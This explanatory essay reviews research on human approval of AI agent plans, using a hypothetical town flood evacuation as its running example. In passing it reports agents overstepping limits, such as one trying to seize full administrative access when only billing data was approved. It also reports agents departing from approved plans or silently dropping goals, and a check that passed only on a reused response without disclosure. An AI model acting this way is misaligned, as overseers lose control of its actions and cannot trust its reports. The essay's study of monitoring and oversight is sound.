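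The pilots and missile crews mostly had to accept or stop what the machine proposed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can rewrite the plan. The researchers gave 248 people recruited online an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The assistant's plans were correct for three of the six everyday tasks and faulty for the other three.

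The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. The first left both planning and execution to the assistant. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third could not change the plan but supervised its execution, and could approve each action, give feedback or replace the action with their own. The fourth did both. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and the researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5.

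| Task | Original plan | Average after editing, by group | Correct result, fully automatic | Correct result, person involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Booking return flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% | 90% |
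| Planning a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% | 22% |

Editing slightly improved one faulty plan, but it lowered the quality of all three correct plans and made the TV repair plan somewhat worse. Across all six tasks, the fully automatic group got the right result 54% of the time and the group involved in both planning and execution 56%, which is not a significant difference. People who took part in either stage were less confident about that stage than the fully automatic group, and taking part made the work more demanding.

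In the two groups that could not edit, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each faulty plan. Average trust was about 87% for both the three faulty plans and the three correct ones, so their trust was almost no indication of whether a plan was any good. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Getting involved helped most when people could correct the source of the error. The currency plan combined a purchase and a sale in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. People who supervised only the execution couldn't add a step, and none of them got the right result. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the execution raised that task's success rate from 6% to 23%, while editing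 the plan alone did not improve it.

Much of this may not carry over to current agents. GPT-3.5 was a weak planner even in 2025, and a modern agent could easily make two transactions from one step. It might also repair a clumsy edit, or ask about it, where the old assistant failed. The participants were new to the software and worked on invented errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, whereas an emergency manager knows the town and has much more at stake.

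Part of the damage to the correct plans also comes from the scoring scale. A plan that already scores 5 out of 5 can't score higher, so any editing mistake, even by a skilled editor, lowers the average. The faulty plans are stronger evidence, because people had plenty of room to improve them and hardly did.

The finding about trust seems the most likely to last. He and colleagues suggest that the faulty plans convinced people because they were well organised and covered most of the task. Newer models write better than GPT-3.5, so their remaining mistakes will probably look at least as convincing.

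### Approval fatigue

A coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and people stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the largest set of figures on it so far. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents.

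Most commands are harmless, so a low rejection rate isn't a fault in itself. To find out whether people would catch a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

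Anthropic also had the classifier that checks actions in auto mode review the commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Adding human review for such a small gain is hard to justify if it means interrupting someone hundreds of times a day.

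These results call for caution because Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, and people may take more care with their own files. The drop after 50 requests may also partly reflect differences between people, if those who click quickly get through more requests. The 89% figure does not measure how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked by mistake.

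Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users choose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of people and work.

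In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic screening is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could recognise a harmless-looking instruction to run a package that secretly steals data. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm. That would suit a town too, since an agent with no access to the bridge barriers can't open them by mistake.

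In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user then has to judge a run of suspicious actions after a long stretch of judging none, much like Bainbridge's plant operators.

### What the rejection rates do and don't show

People seem to treat plans differently from single commands, as Anthropic says, but the 39% figure does not prove that they review plans carefully. A user who has found no fault in a plan might still reject it because the agent misunderstood a vague request, because they have changed their mind, or because they want another round of planning before work starts.

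Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty and two reviewers each reject 39. One catches 18 of the faulty plans and rejects 21 sound ones, while the other picks plans at random and catches about 8 faulty ones. The rejection rate alone therefore doesn't measure how well a reviewer spots faulty plans. The tester study is much more informative than the rates from ordinary use because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Anthropic reports no such test for plans.

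HULA is a coding agent that the software company Atlassian built into Jira, its tool for tracking work. Wannita Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reported in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) that engineers approved 82% of HULA's plans. That is a rejection rate of 18%, less than half of Claude Code's. HULA's plans may have been better, its tasks simpler, or its users less careful. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

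The tester study supports letting software screen single actions, since a person who reads hundreds of commands misses most of the dangerous ones, while a classifier, which doesn't tire, catches most of them. It doesn't show that a classifier could approve a plan in the manager's place. The dangerous commands in such tests are dangerous by almost anyone's standards. In the evacuation, each of the 180 bus runs could pass every safety check even if the plan evacuated the nursing home last.

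More fundamentally, a classifier like this needs a description of what the user wants. Anthropic's classifier checks whether actions fit the user's intent. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee had asked for permission to read billing data, and the agent tried to get full administrative control of the account. The classifier could catch this because the employee had already said how much access the agent needed. If nobody has decided whether keeping neighbours together matters more than finishing early, the classifier has nothing to compare the schedule with. If it guessed, it would be setting the town's priorities, when its job is to protect them.

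This limit would remain even with a better classifier, and it would be easier to overlook. When software reliably stops dangerous actions, there are fewer visible accidents, and the town may conclude that the plans themselves are being handled well.

### Six decisions instead of 180 bus runs

The manager's attention is limited, so the town has to choose what the manager should check. Checking all 180 bus runs at 20 seconds each would take an hour, and most of that hour would probably be wasted. If the manager caught bad runs at the same rates as the testers caught dangerous commands, 17% for the first 50 runs and 5% for the other 130, the chance of spotting one bad run placed at random would be about 8%. Bus runs aren't computer commands and the real figure could be much higher, but an ordinary program can check all 180 in a moment. It can confirm that every bus has enough seats, no bus is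 in two places at once and the schedule covers every street.

The plan also contains perhaps six choices that no such program can settle. At five minutes each, they take half an hour.

| Choice | When the manager can make it |
|---|---|
| Which 200 people from the largest district go to another shelter | Before the flood season |
| When the nursing home leaves, and in which vehicles | Before the flood season |
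| Which district leaves first | Before the flood season, unless the water rises somewhere unexpected |
| At what water level the buses stop crossing the bridge | Before the flood season |
| Whether to run with no spare seats or ask some people to drive | On the night, once the town knows how many buses will start |
| Whether a 90-minute round trip is realistic | On the night, after a call to the dispatcher |

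If the town has made the first four in advance, only ten minutes' work is left. The town would still lose its spare round if the buses waited at the depot for those ten minutes, but they can start collecting people while the manager phones the dispatcher, as long as the software keeps them off the river road until the manager consents.

A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" does not allow a partial approval like this, or approval of the schedule on condition that at least 59 buses start. When the manager wants a change, it is probably safer to tell the agent what to change and why than to edit 180 lines by hand. Some of the damage that participants did in the GPT-3.5 experiment came from having to edit steps in a format with its own rules. After any change, the program should repeat its checks on the new version and show the manager everything that has changed, such as the two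 streets that moved to make room for the nursing home.

Consent suits the release of each round, because nobody can call 3,000 people back from a flooded road. A veto suits decisions where waiting would do more harm than a mistake, such as sending a bus on a longer detour, which the agent announces two minutes before the bus reaches the turning. Someone must be able to read and answer the message in those two minutes, so the software should send it to a person whose only job at that moment is to watch for such messages. If nobody is free to do that, the town can in practice only review the decision afterwards.

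Later review is enough for the order of streets and for short detours. Software companies already use it on a larger scale. Anthropic describes how agents at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, work through the night and leave finished changes for people to review in the morning. This works because the changes aren't used until someone has read them. A bus run can't wait for review, but the evacuation has three rounds, and reviewing the first can still improve the other two. If the record shows that detours added ten minutes to most trips, the manager learns that the 90-minute estimate was wrong and can ask those with cars among the 6,000 people still waiting to start driving.

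## Holding execution to the approved plan

Once the buses are moving, the manager's approval matters only if the drivers and the software still do what the manager approved. They also need some leeway, so that a driver who finds a tree across the road can go around it without waiting for permission. But an agent that is free to reroute a bus may also be free to move the nursing home to a later round, which the manager would object to. The town has to decide beforehand which parts of the plan are fixed, and it needs a way to find out what the agent changed.

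### What approval binds, and whom

An unapproved plan is a forecast of what the agent intends to do. Felder and colleagues argue that approval turns it into a record of what the person allowed. That record can contain commitments, assumptions and details. "No shelter above capacity" is a commitment, which the agent may not break without asking. "A round trip takes 90 minutes" is an assumption. Nobody can guarantee it, but if it is false, the manager's reason for approving the plan no longer holds. "Bus 14 leaves Mill Street at 7:10" is a detail, which the agent can change as long as it still keeps the commitments. If the plan doesn't mark which lines are commitments, assumptions or details, the agent has to guess.

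Approval binds the agent, any other software it gives work to, and people, including the manager. If the town has told the nursing home to be ready for the first round, a manager who changes this by phone causes the same trouble as an agent that changes it silently. The manager has the authority to make the change, but should still record it and tell the home.

Approving a plan does not ensure that an agent will follow it. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about an agent that explained the requirements correctly but then left them out of its work.

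### Plans as commitments and plans as resources

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats plans as commitments that settle later choices. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that people who have adopted a plan need a special reason to give it up. Plans usually start out sketchy, and people fill in the details when the time comes.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for an artificial agent in which a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent does. The agent normally ignores options that conflict with its plans, but an override lets it reconsider when something important enough comes up. The override is hard to set, because the agent never stops deliberating if it is too sensitive, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent sticks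 to plans that no longer make sense, such as sending buses towards a flooded road.

Parties who share a plan also have obligations to each other. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops a formal theory called SharedPlans, in which members of a group can leave the details of a task to one another but are committed to the success of the whole. A related theory by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque adds that anyone who gives up on the shared goal must tell the others. If the town's agent works out that it can move only 8,000 of the 9,000 people and starts arranging the best possible evacuation of 8,000, it has dropped the goal without telling anyone, even if its new schedule is excellent. The town can require the agent to give notice whether or not a language model really has commitments.

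The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources people interpret as they act, and that no plan fully determines what they will do. In her best-known example, someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route from the bank, but once in the water they respond to the current with whatever skill they have. The plan helps by getting them into a good position.

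The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Bratman also expects people to fill in plans as they go, but they address different mistakes. Drivers will phone the manager about every fallen branch if the whole schedule is binding, and the manager hasn't approved anything in particular if all of it is open to interpretation. It is reasonable to treat a detail as firm when somebody with authority has chosen it or other people are relying on it. The nursing home's place in the first round is firm for both reasons, while the order of streets usually meets neither condition.

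### How far agents follow their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan for each task and then carry it out one step at a time. The plan stayed in the model's instructions, but nothing enforced it. A program checked whether the model had carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions between them.

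| Type of task | Runs that kept the declared order, by model |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation | 22–27% |
| Fixing software bugs | 12–25% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents were much less likely to follow longer plans in order. On the household tasks, they kept the steps in order in 37–50% of runs with four or five steps, in 5–21% with six or seven, and in none with more than ten, though few plans were that long.

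These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the checking program scored only 0.31 and 0.34 against two human judges, but the judges scored just 0.35 against each other. If two people read the same plan and log and disagree about whether the agent followed the plan, the plan was probably too vague to constrain the agent.

Oota and colleagues also built software that enforced the structure of a plan, and compared success rates on the household tasks. With the DeepSeek model, success was 48% without enforcement and 56% when the software followed a fixed plan with no revisions. It rose to 63% when the agent could revise the remaining steps after each result, and to 84% when a coordinating agent split the task into subgoals for other agents. The highest rate, 92%, came from trying several plans and keeping the best outcome, which is impossible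 with real buses. With another model, Qwen, the fixed plan made almost no difference (54% and 55%). Letting an agent change its steps in an orderly way therefore helped much more than holding it to the original ones.

A larger study, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), looked at plans that agents had received from someone else. It analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions set out four stages: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and check the fix. Nobody had approved these instructions for the particular bug, so they were closer to a standing procedure than an approved plan.

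The researchers scored how well each run complied:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned stages that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent added stages of its own. An agent that found the code, changed it and stopped would score 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall. The overall score works for comparing thousands of runs, but it ignores what happens within a stage. An evacuation that loaded, drove and unloaded every bus in the right order would score 1 even if everyone went to the wrong shelter.

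Agents fixed fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan, and a poor plan with a stage missing did more harm than no plan. Part of that harm came from DeepSeek-R1, an older model that began producing badly formatted commands when its instructions changed, so the effect may be smaller in agents that handle such changes better. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) similarly kept the plan visible during execution because they didn't rely on agents to remember it.

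Some departures were sensible. When the instructions put the fix before the test, one model often wrote the test first anyway, which is normal good practice. The agent could solve some bugs only without the plan, because with the plan it wrote a faulty test and kept trying to pass it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports drift in 86% and 78% of ordinary runs on two sets of bugs. Successful runs followed the plan more closely on average, but the unplanned behaviour in them looked productive. The rate of departures is therefore a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

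Plans clearly influence agents' actions. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first. Switching that priority changed the agents' next choice by about 60 to 99 percentage points. Agents seem to follow a clear instruction about the next step but lose track over a long sequence. Following the plan didn't reliably help, since success on full tasks ranged from 19 points below the no-plan result to 8 points above it.

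Most of these studies used small or older models. The best current agents can probably keep to longer plans, but an approver still has no good reason to assume they do.

### What changes when an agent replans

Replanning can help an agent complete a task, but it can also drop something the person wanted. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 website tasks for which experts had marked the essential steps. Replanning once after a failure substantially improved success. But plans written in a formal planning language then omitted 15% of the expert steps, up from 2%. Plans in ordinary language lost hardly any steps, though fewer of their steps fully matched the experts'.

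A missing step may be harmless if the agent has found another route to the same result, as is often the case on a website. In the evacuation, though, the missing step could be the phone call to tell a shelter to expect wheelchair users. MAPGEN, the Mars planner, limited this risk by staying close to the previous schedule. A language-model agent that writes a new plan from scratch has no tendency to do this unless someone builds it in, so software should check each new version against the full list of commitments.

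### Treating the plan as the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Five treated an agent's plan as a reliable proxy for its work and judged the result partly by how good the plan looked. One read the plan and the final result but didn't care what the agent did in between. Participants rarely watched agents work, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

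This shortcut works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and the experiments above give little reason to expect that it will. The interviews can't show how common the habit is, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that careful people have similar gaps. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without looking closely. When developers stepped in, they were mostly correcting a misunderstood task and only rarely stopping a risky action. A town manager would have the same gap if they studied the schedule thoroughly and then approved changes to it without looking closely.

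### Records that show what the agent did

A complete log isn't much use to a manager with three minutes to read it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other AI models could find the entries that matter. In one test, eight models read 100 logs from real programming sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The models had to identify the decision and point to the evidence for it.

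With the raw log, the eight models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of sessions. When the researchers grouped each log by activity and linked every request to the agent's actions and reply, all eight models improved, and the range rose to 37–61%. Among three models examined more closely, the average success rate with raw logs fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest. A monitor like this could help a manager find changes worth questioning, but it would miss many of them.

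Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as a set of reviews. One review checks whether a change to the plan needs further testing, disclosure to the user or fresh approval. In one of five demonstrations, the agent's backup method had changed how an experiment was randomised, and the review caught this and restored the original method. In another, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because the software reused an old response. Without the reviews, the agent disclosed neither problem. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the method, so the cases don't show how often it works.

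The reused response is a warning for the town, whose dispatch software could report that every bus is on the road because it is still displaying positions from 20 minutes ago. Felder and colleagues recommend that a record keep the agent's account separate from any independent check. The town's record should therefore show the agent's claim to have delivered 3,000 people next to the count at the shelter doors.

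A record should also show what nobody checked. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, the last step of one participant's plan was to compare the finished work with every original requirement. The agent copied this step into its log as part of the plan but never did it. Agents broke fewer commitments with Waypoint, but 49 of its 210 checks needed human judgement and were still open when the agents finished. A check such as "the dispatcher confirms that the road is passable" can protect people only if it is completed before the buses leave.

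### When people keep to the plan too long

The opposite mistake is to carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense, which aviation researchers call plan continuation error. In June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway, killing 11 people. Investigators cited the crew's failure to abandon the approach after severe storms had reached the airport. Judith Orasanu and colleagues studied decision errors in U.S. airline accidents and found that about three-quarters of the tactical errors involved continuing with the original plan despite warning signs.

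Accidents are a biased sample because nobody investigates the flights that continued and landed safely. But an MIT study of flights arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth found that pilots flew through storms in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters, and more often when they were late or following another aircraft. Because continuing usually works, it is harder to recognise when it won't.

Escalation of commitment is a related problem, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier chosen a part that then did badly gave that part about $13 million of a possible $20 million. Students who had not made the first choice, or had seen it succeed, gave roughly $9 million.

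No experiment seems to have tested whether either problem gets better or worse when a machine drafts the plan. They could get better, because a manager who didn't write the schedule may be less attached to it, as Staw's result suggests, and an agent can produce a replacement in minutes. They could also get worse, because the manager has publicly signed the plan, knows less about why it should work, and may not recognise the signs that it is failing. Continuing is also the easiest choice when software keeps dispatching buses unless someone intervenes.

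A town could test this in a drill. Half the managers would start with their own plan and half with the agent's, and both groups would receive the same gradually worsening reports from the river road. The organisers would measure how long each group took to change plans. Until someone runs this test, the safest approach is to write down before the flood, when nobody is attached to the plan yet, the conditions for reconsidering it.

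### A procedure for the approved plan

The town can turn these lessons into a short, numbered list of commitments attached to the schedule. Each entry includes a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own report and what happens if the check fails.

| No. | Commitment | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone has a seat before the bridge closes | Seats left against people left, after every round and every breakdown | Manager approves a new plan |
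| 2 | No shelter exceeds its capacity | Count at the door | Software sends no more buses there |
| 3 | No bus carries more than 50 people | Driver's count | Manager's approval needed first |
| 4 | The nursing home leaves in the first round | Call from the home | Manager's approval needed first |
| 5 | One spare round remains | Clock and measured trip times | Agent alerts the manager immediately |
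| 6 | No bus crosses above the marked water level | River gauge | Software stops the buses and alerts the manager |

Each item keeps its number when the agent redrafts the plan, so anyone can trace what happened to it. The agent logs all other departures from the plan with the time, reason and evidence, but doesn't ask for approval.

The agent needs fresh approval if a change would break a commitment, use up a reserve, or move risk from one group of people to another. It also needs approval if an assumption behind the original decision proves false. This list of conditions should stay short to avoid approval fatigue. Approval has to come before the irreversible step, which for a bus is leaving for the river road.

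### Twenty buses fail after approval

Suppose the manager has approved the schedule, and then water gets into the depot and disables 20 of the 60 buses before any have left. The other 40 carry 2,000 people per round, so the approved three rounds would move only 6,000. The agent can add a fourth round, which would bring the total to 8,000 and use up all 6 hours.

The check on commitment 1 now fails by 1,000 seats. An agent that only had to produce a workable schedule could cut the last 1,000 people from the list, or leave out the streets that take longest to reach. Either way, it would have chosen who stays behind. It should instead report the shortfall and the options, and a person should decide.

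The manager could borrow buses from a neighbouring town or let people stand. Both options get harder with each round that leaves before the decision:

| Change takes effect from | Borrowed buses needed | Or people standing on each bus |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Round 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Round 4 | 20 | 25 |

The manager can choose without holding up the whole evacuation. The first 40 buses can leave with 2,000 people while the manager phones the neighbouring town. Waiting until the second round gives the manager 90 minutes to decide and only raises the number of borrowed buses from five to seven. If the buses waited at the depot instead, the town would lose the fourth round and leave another 2,000 people behind.

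The manager could also ask 1,000 people to drive. The buses could then carry everyone else before the bridge closed, but with no time to spare. If the first round took 95 minutes instead of 90, only two more would fit, and the buses would carry 6,000 people in total. If 3,000 people drive, 40 buses can move the other 6,000 in three rounds, which restores the spare 90 minutes. The agent can calculate this, but the manager has to judge whether 3,000 residents have cars and would leave when asked.

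The timing of the breakdown matters as much as its size. If the same 20 buses failed just after the first full round, 3,000 people would already be safe, and the other 40 buses could move the remaining 6,000 in exactly three more rounds. Everyone would still have a seat, but there would be no spare round. A rule that required fresh approval "if 20 buses fail" would treat both cases alike. It would also miss the failure of a single bus before the start, which would leave 150 people for a fourth round. Checking the number of seats after each change would catch all three cases.

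## Keeping people able to plan without the machine

The breakdown procedure depends on someone in the office still being able to plan. The manager has to judge quickly whether five borrowed buses are enough, and if the agent itself fails, the staff have to run the simpler plan on file. But a manager who has approved the agent's drafts for three years may not have built a schedule in that time, and a duty officer who joined last year may never have built one.

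NASA researchers distinguish three reasons crews of automated aircraft fail in unusual situations. They may have lost track of what the aircraft is doing, their skills may have faded, or they may never have really learned those skills. A good briefing can help an emergency manager who has lost track of an evacuation catch up, but it can't teach someone to plan an evacuation. Remedies for faded or missing skills therefore have to start long before a flood.

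### Skills that fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 hours of experience, most of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. Their manual control had held up well. During the arrival, they flew without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, and stayed on course in 47 of 48 tests, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised flying that way.

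The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. None of them still practised it, and only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. The pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they didn't keep checking where they were and what had to happen next.

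The researchers also switched off the system that would have warned the crew of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots commented on it and 11 compared it with another altimeter, but 12 strayed from their altitude.

Pilots who more often reported thinking about something other than the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that following the automation's work closely may preserve navigation skill. Another possible explanation for the correlation is that less careful pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

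Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated cockpits, so the study shows that their skills were weak but doesn't prove that automation weakened them. Their skills had probably faded, though, since all 16 remembered thorough training in the older kind of navigation. This also fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their manual control but got significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and calculating.

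### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The evidence that AI causes skills to fade is less clear. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, this was the only study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse unaided after using AI.

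Lost skill may not be the explanation. The study was not randomised, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may simply have been busier. They also still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, because the centres switched it on and off by date. It would be surprising if a skill that experts use so often faded in three months. A change of habit seems more likely, such as waiting for the AI's box to appear on the screen even on days when the AI is off.

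A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
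|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, which didn't help them find more polyps. The less experienced doctors presumably improved during the roughly two-year trial, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

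An evacuation office would need to know whether its officers have only got used to waiting for the agent's draft or have lost the ability to plan. If it is only a habit, telling them early that there won't be a draft that night may be enough, but officers who can no longer plan need practice.

### Skills that people never learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

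Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Gradually handed over more of the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
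| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last row suggests that people can let a machine write the first draft and still learn if they study it. But each row describes only a handful of people. They chose their own approaches, so the keenest learners may have picked the best ones. The experiment also covered less than an hour's work with an older model, GPT-4o.

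Other experiments had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers later removed without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their earlier scores with AI overstated their ability. So a town can't tell from an officer's good work with the agent how well the officer would manage without it.

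AI help doesn't always stop people from learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with polyp-marking AI with doctors who had trained without it. Those who trained with it later did better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, but the result makes sense, because software that marks a polyp shows trainees what to look for while they still do the examination themselves. An agent that writes a whole evacuation plan, however, does the part that a trainee needs to practise.

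### How much of this concerns planning

Very little of the evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from planning. It comes from studies of doctors finding polyps, which is mainly a visual skill, and of programmers learning to use a tool. None of the researchers followed professional planners before and after they started using a planning agent, so the claim that an emergency manager will lose the ability to plan is an inference from other skills.

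*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) came closest to testing it. Over nine weeks, students with no experience of flight planning came in every two weeks to work out headings, travel times and fuel for flights. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished. One group always used a manual flight computer, a kind of circular slide rule. Another used it only in the first and last sessions and used an automated version in between. A third group alternated between the two.

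| Group | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Automated in between | 78% | 37% |

The automated group's score fell significantly more than that of the group that always worked by hand. In the last session, the automated group also took longer (about 10 minutes, compared with 7) and found the work more demanding. But the groups' final scores did not differ significantly, and even students who worked by hand every two weeks got much worse. Almost all of their decline came between the first and second sessions. Volz deliberately gave them no feedback, so they may have been practising their mistakes.

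These calculations are only part of flight planning. The students didn't choose a route or weigh any risks. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of skills in 24 airline pilots, some of whom had not flown for up to two years. Their skills in collecting information, combining it and estimating seemed to fade more than their planning skills did. This finding is tentative because each group had only eight pilots, and it concerns time away from flying, not the use of automation.

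If the same pattern holds in an emergency office, a manager might still know how to put a plan together but no longer be able to tell whether 90 minutes is a believable round trip. The manager needs that ability to judge the agent's draft.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game, which probably requires some planning ahead. Players with AI help finished with 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for players without it. They had no reliable advantage in a round without AI, but they rated their own performance in that round higher than the other players rated theirs. A manager who feels able to plan well without the agent may therefore be mistaken.

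### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. People who use agents get worse at looking for evidence and questioning what they read because they practice both less. They then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing, and miss more errors. If developers treat these people's approvals as a sign of quality and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which weakens scrutiny further.

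There is some support for the claim that skills weaken, mainly for skills people have stopped practising. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings showing weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But a brain working less hard during one essay doesn't necessarily mean the person has lost the ability to write another.

Most of this evidence also concerns people who let a machine do the work, not people who check that work carefully. Careful checking is a form of practice. The programmers who studied the AI's code scored highest on the quiz, and the pilots who kept thinking about the flight navigated best. These are only correlations, but they suggest the harm comes from inattentive oversight. An approver who predicts how long an evacuation should take, and then finds out why the agent's estimate differs, may even become a better planner.

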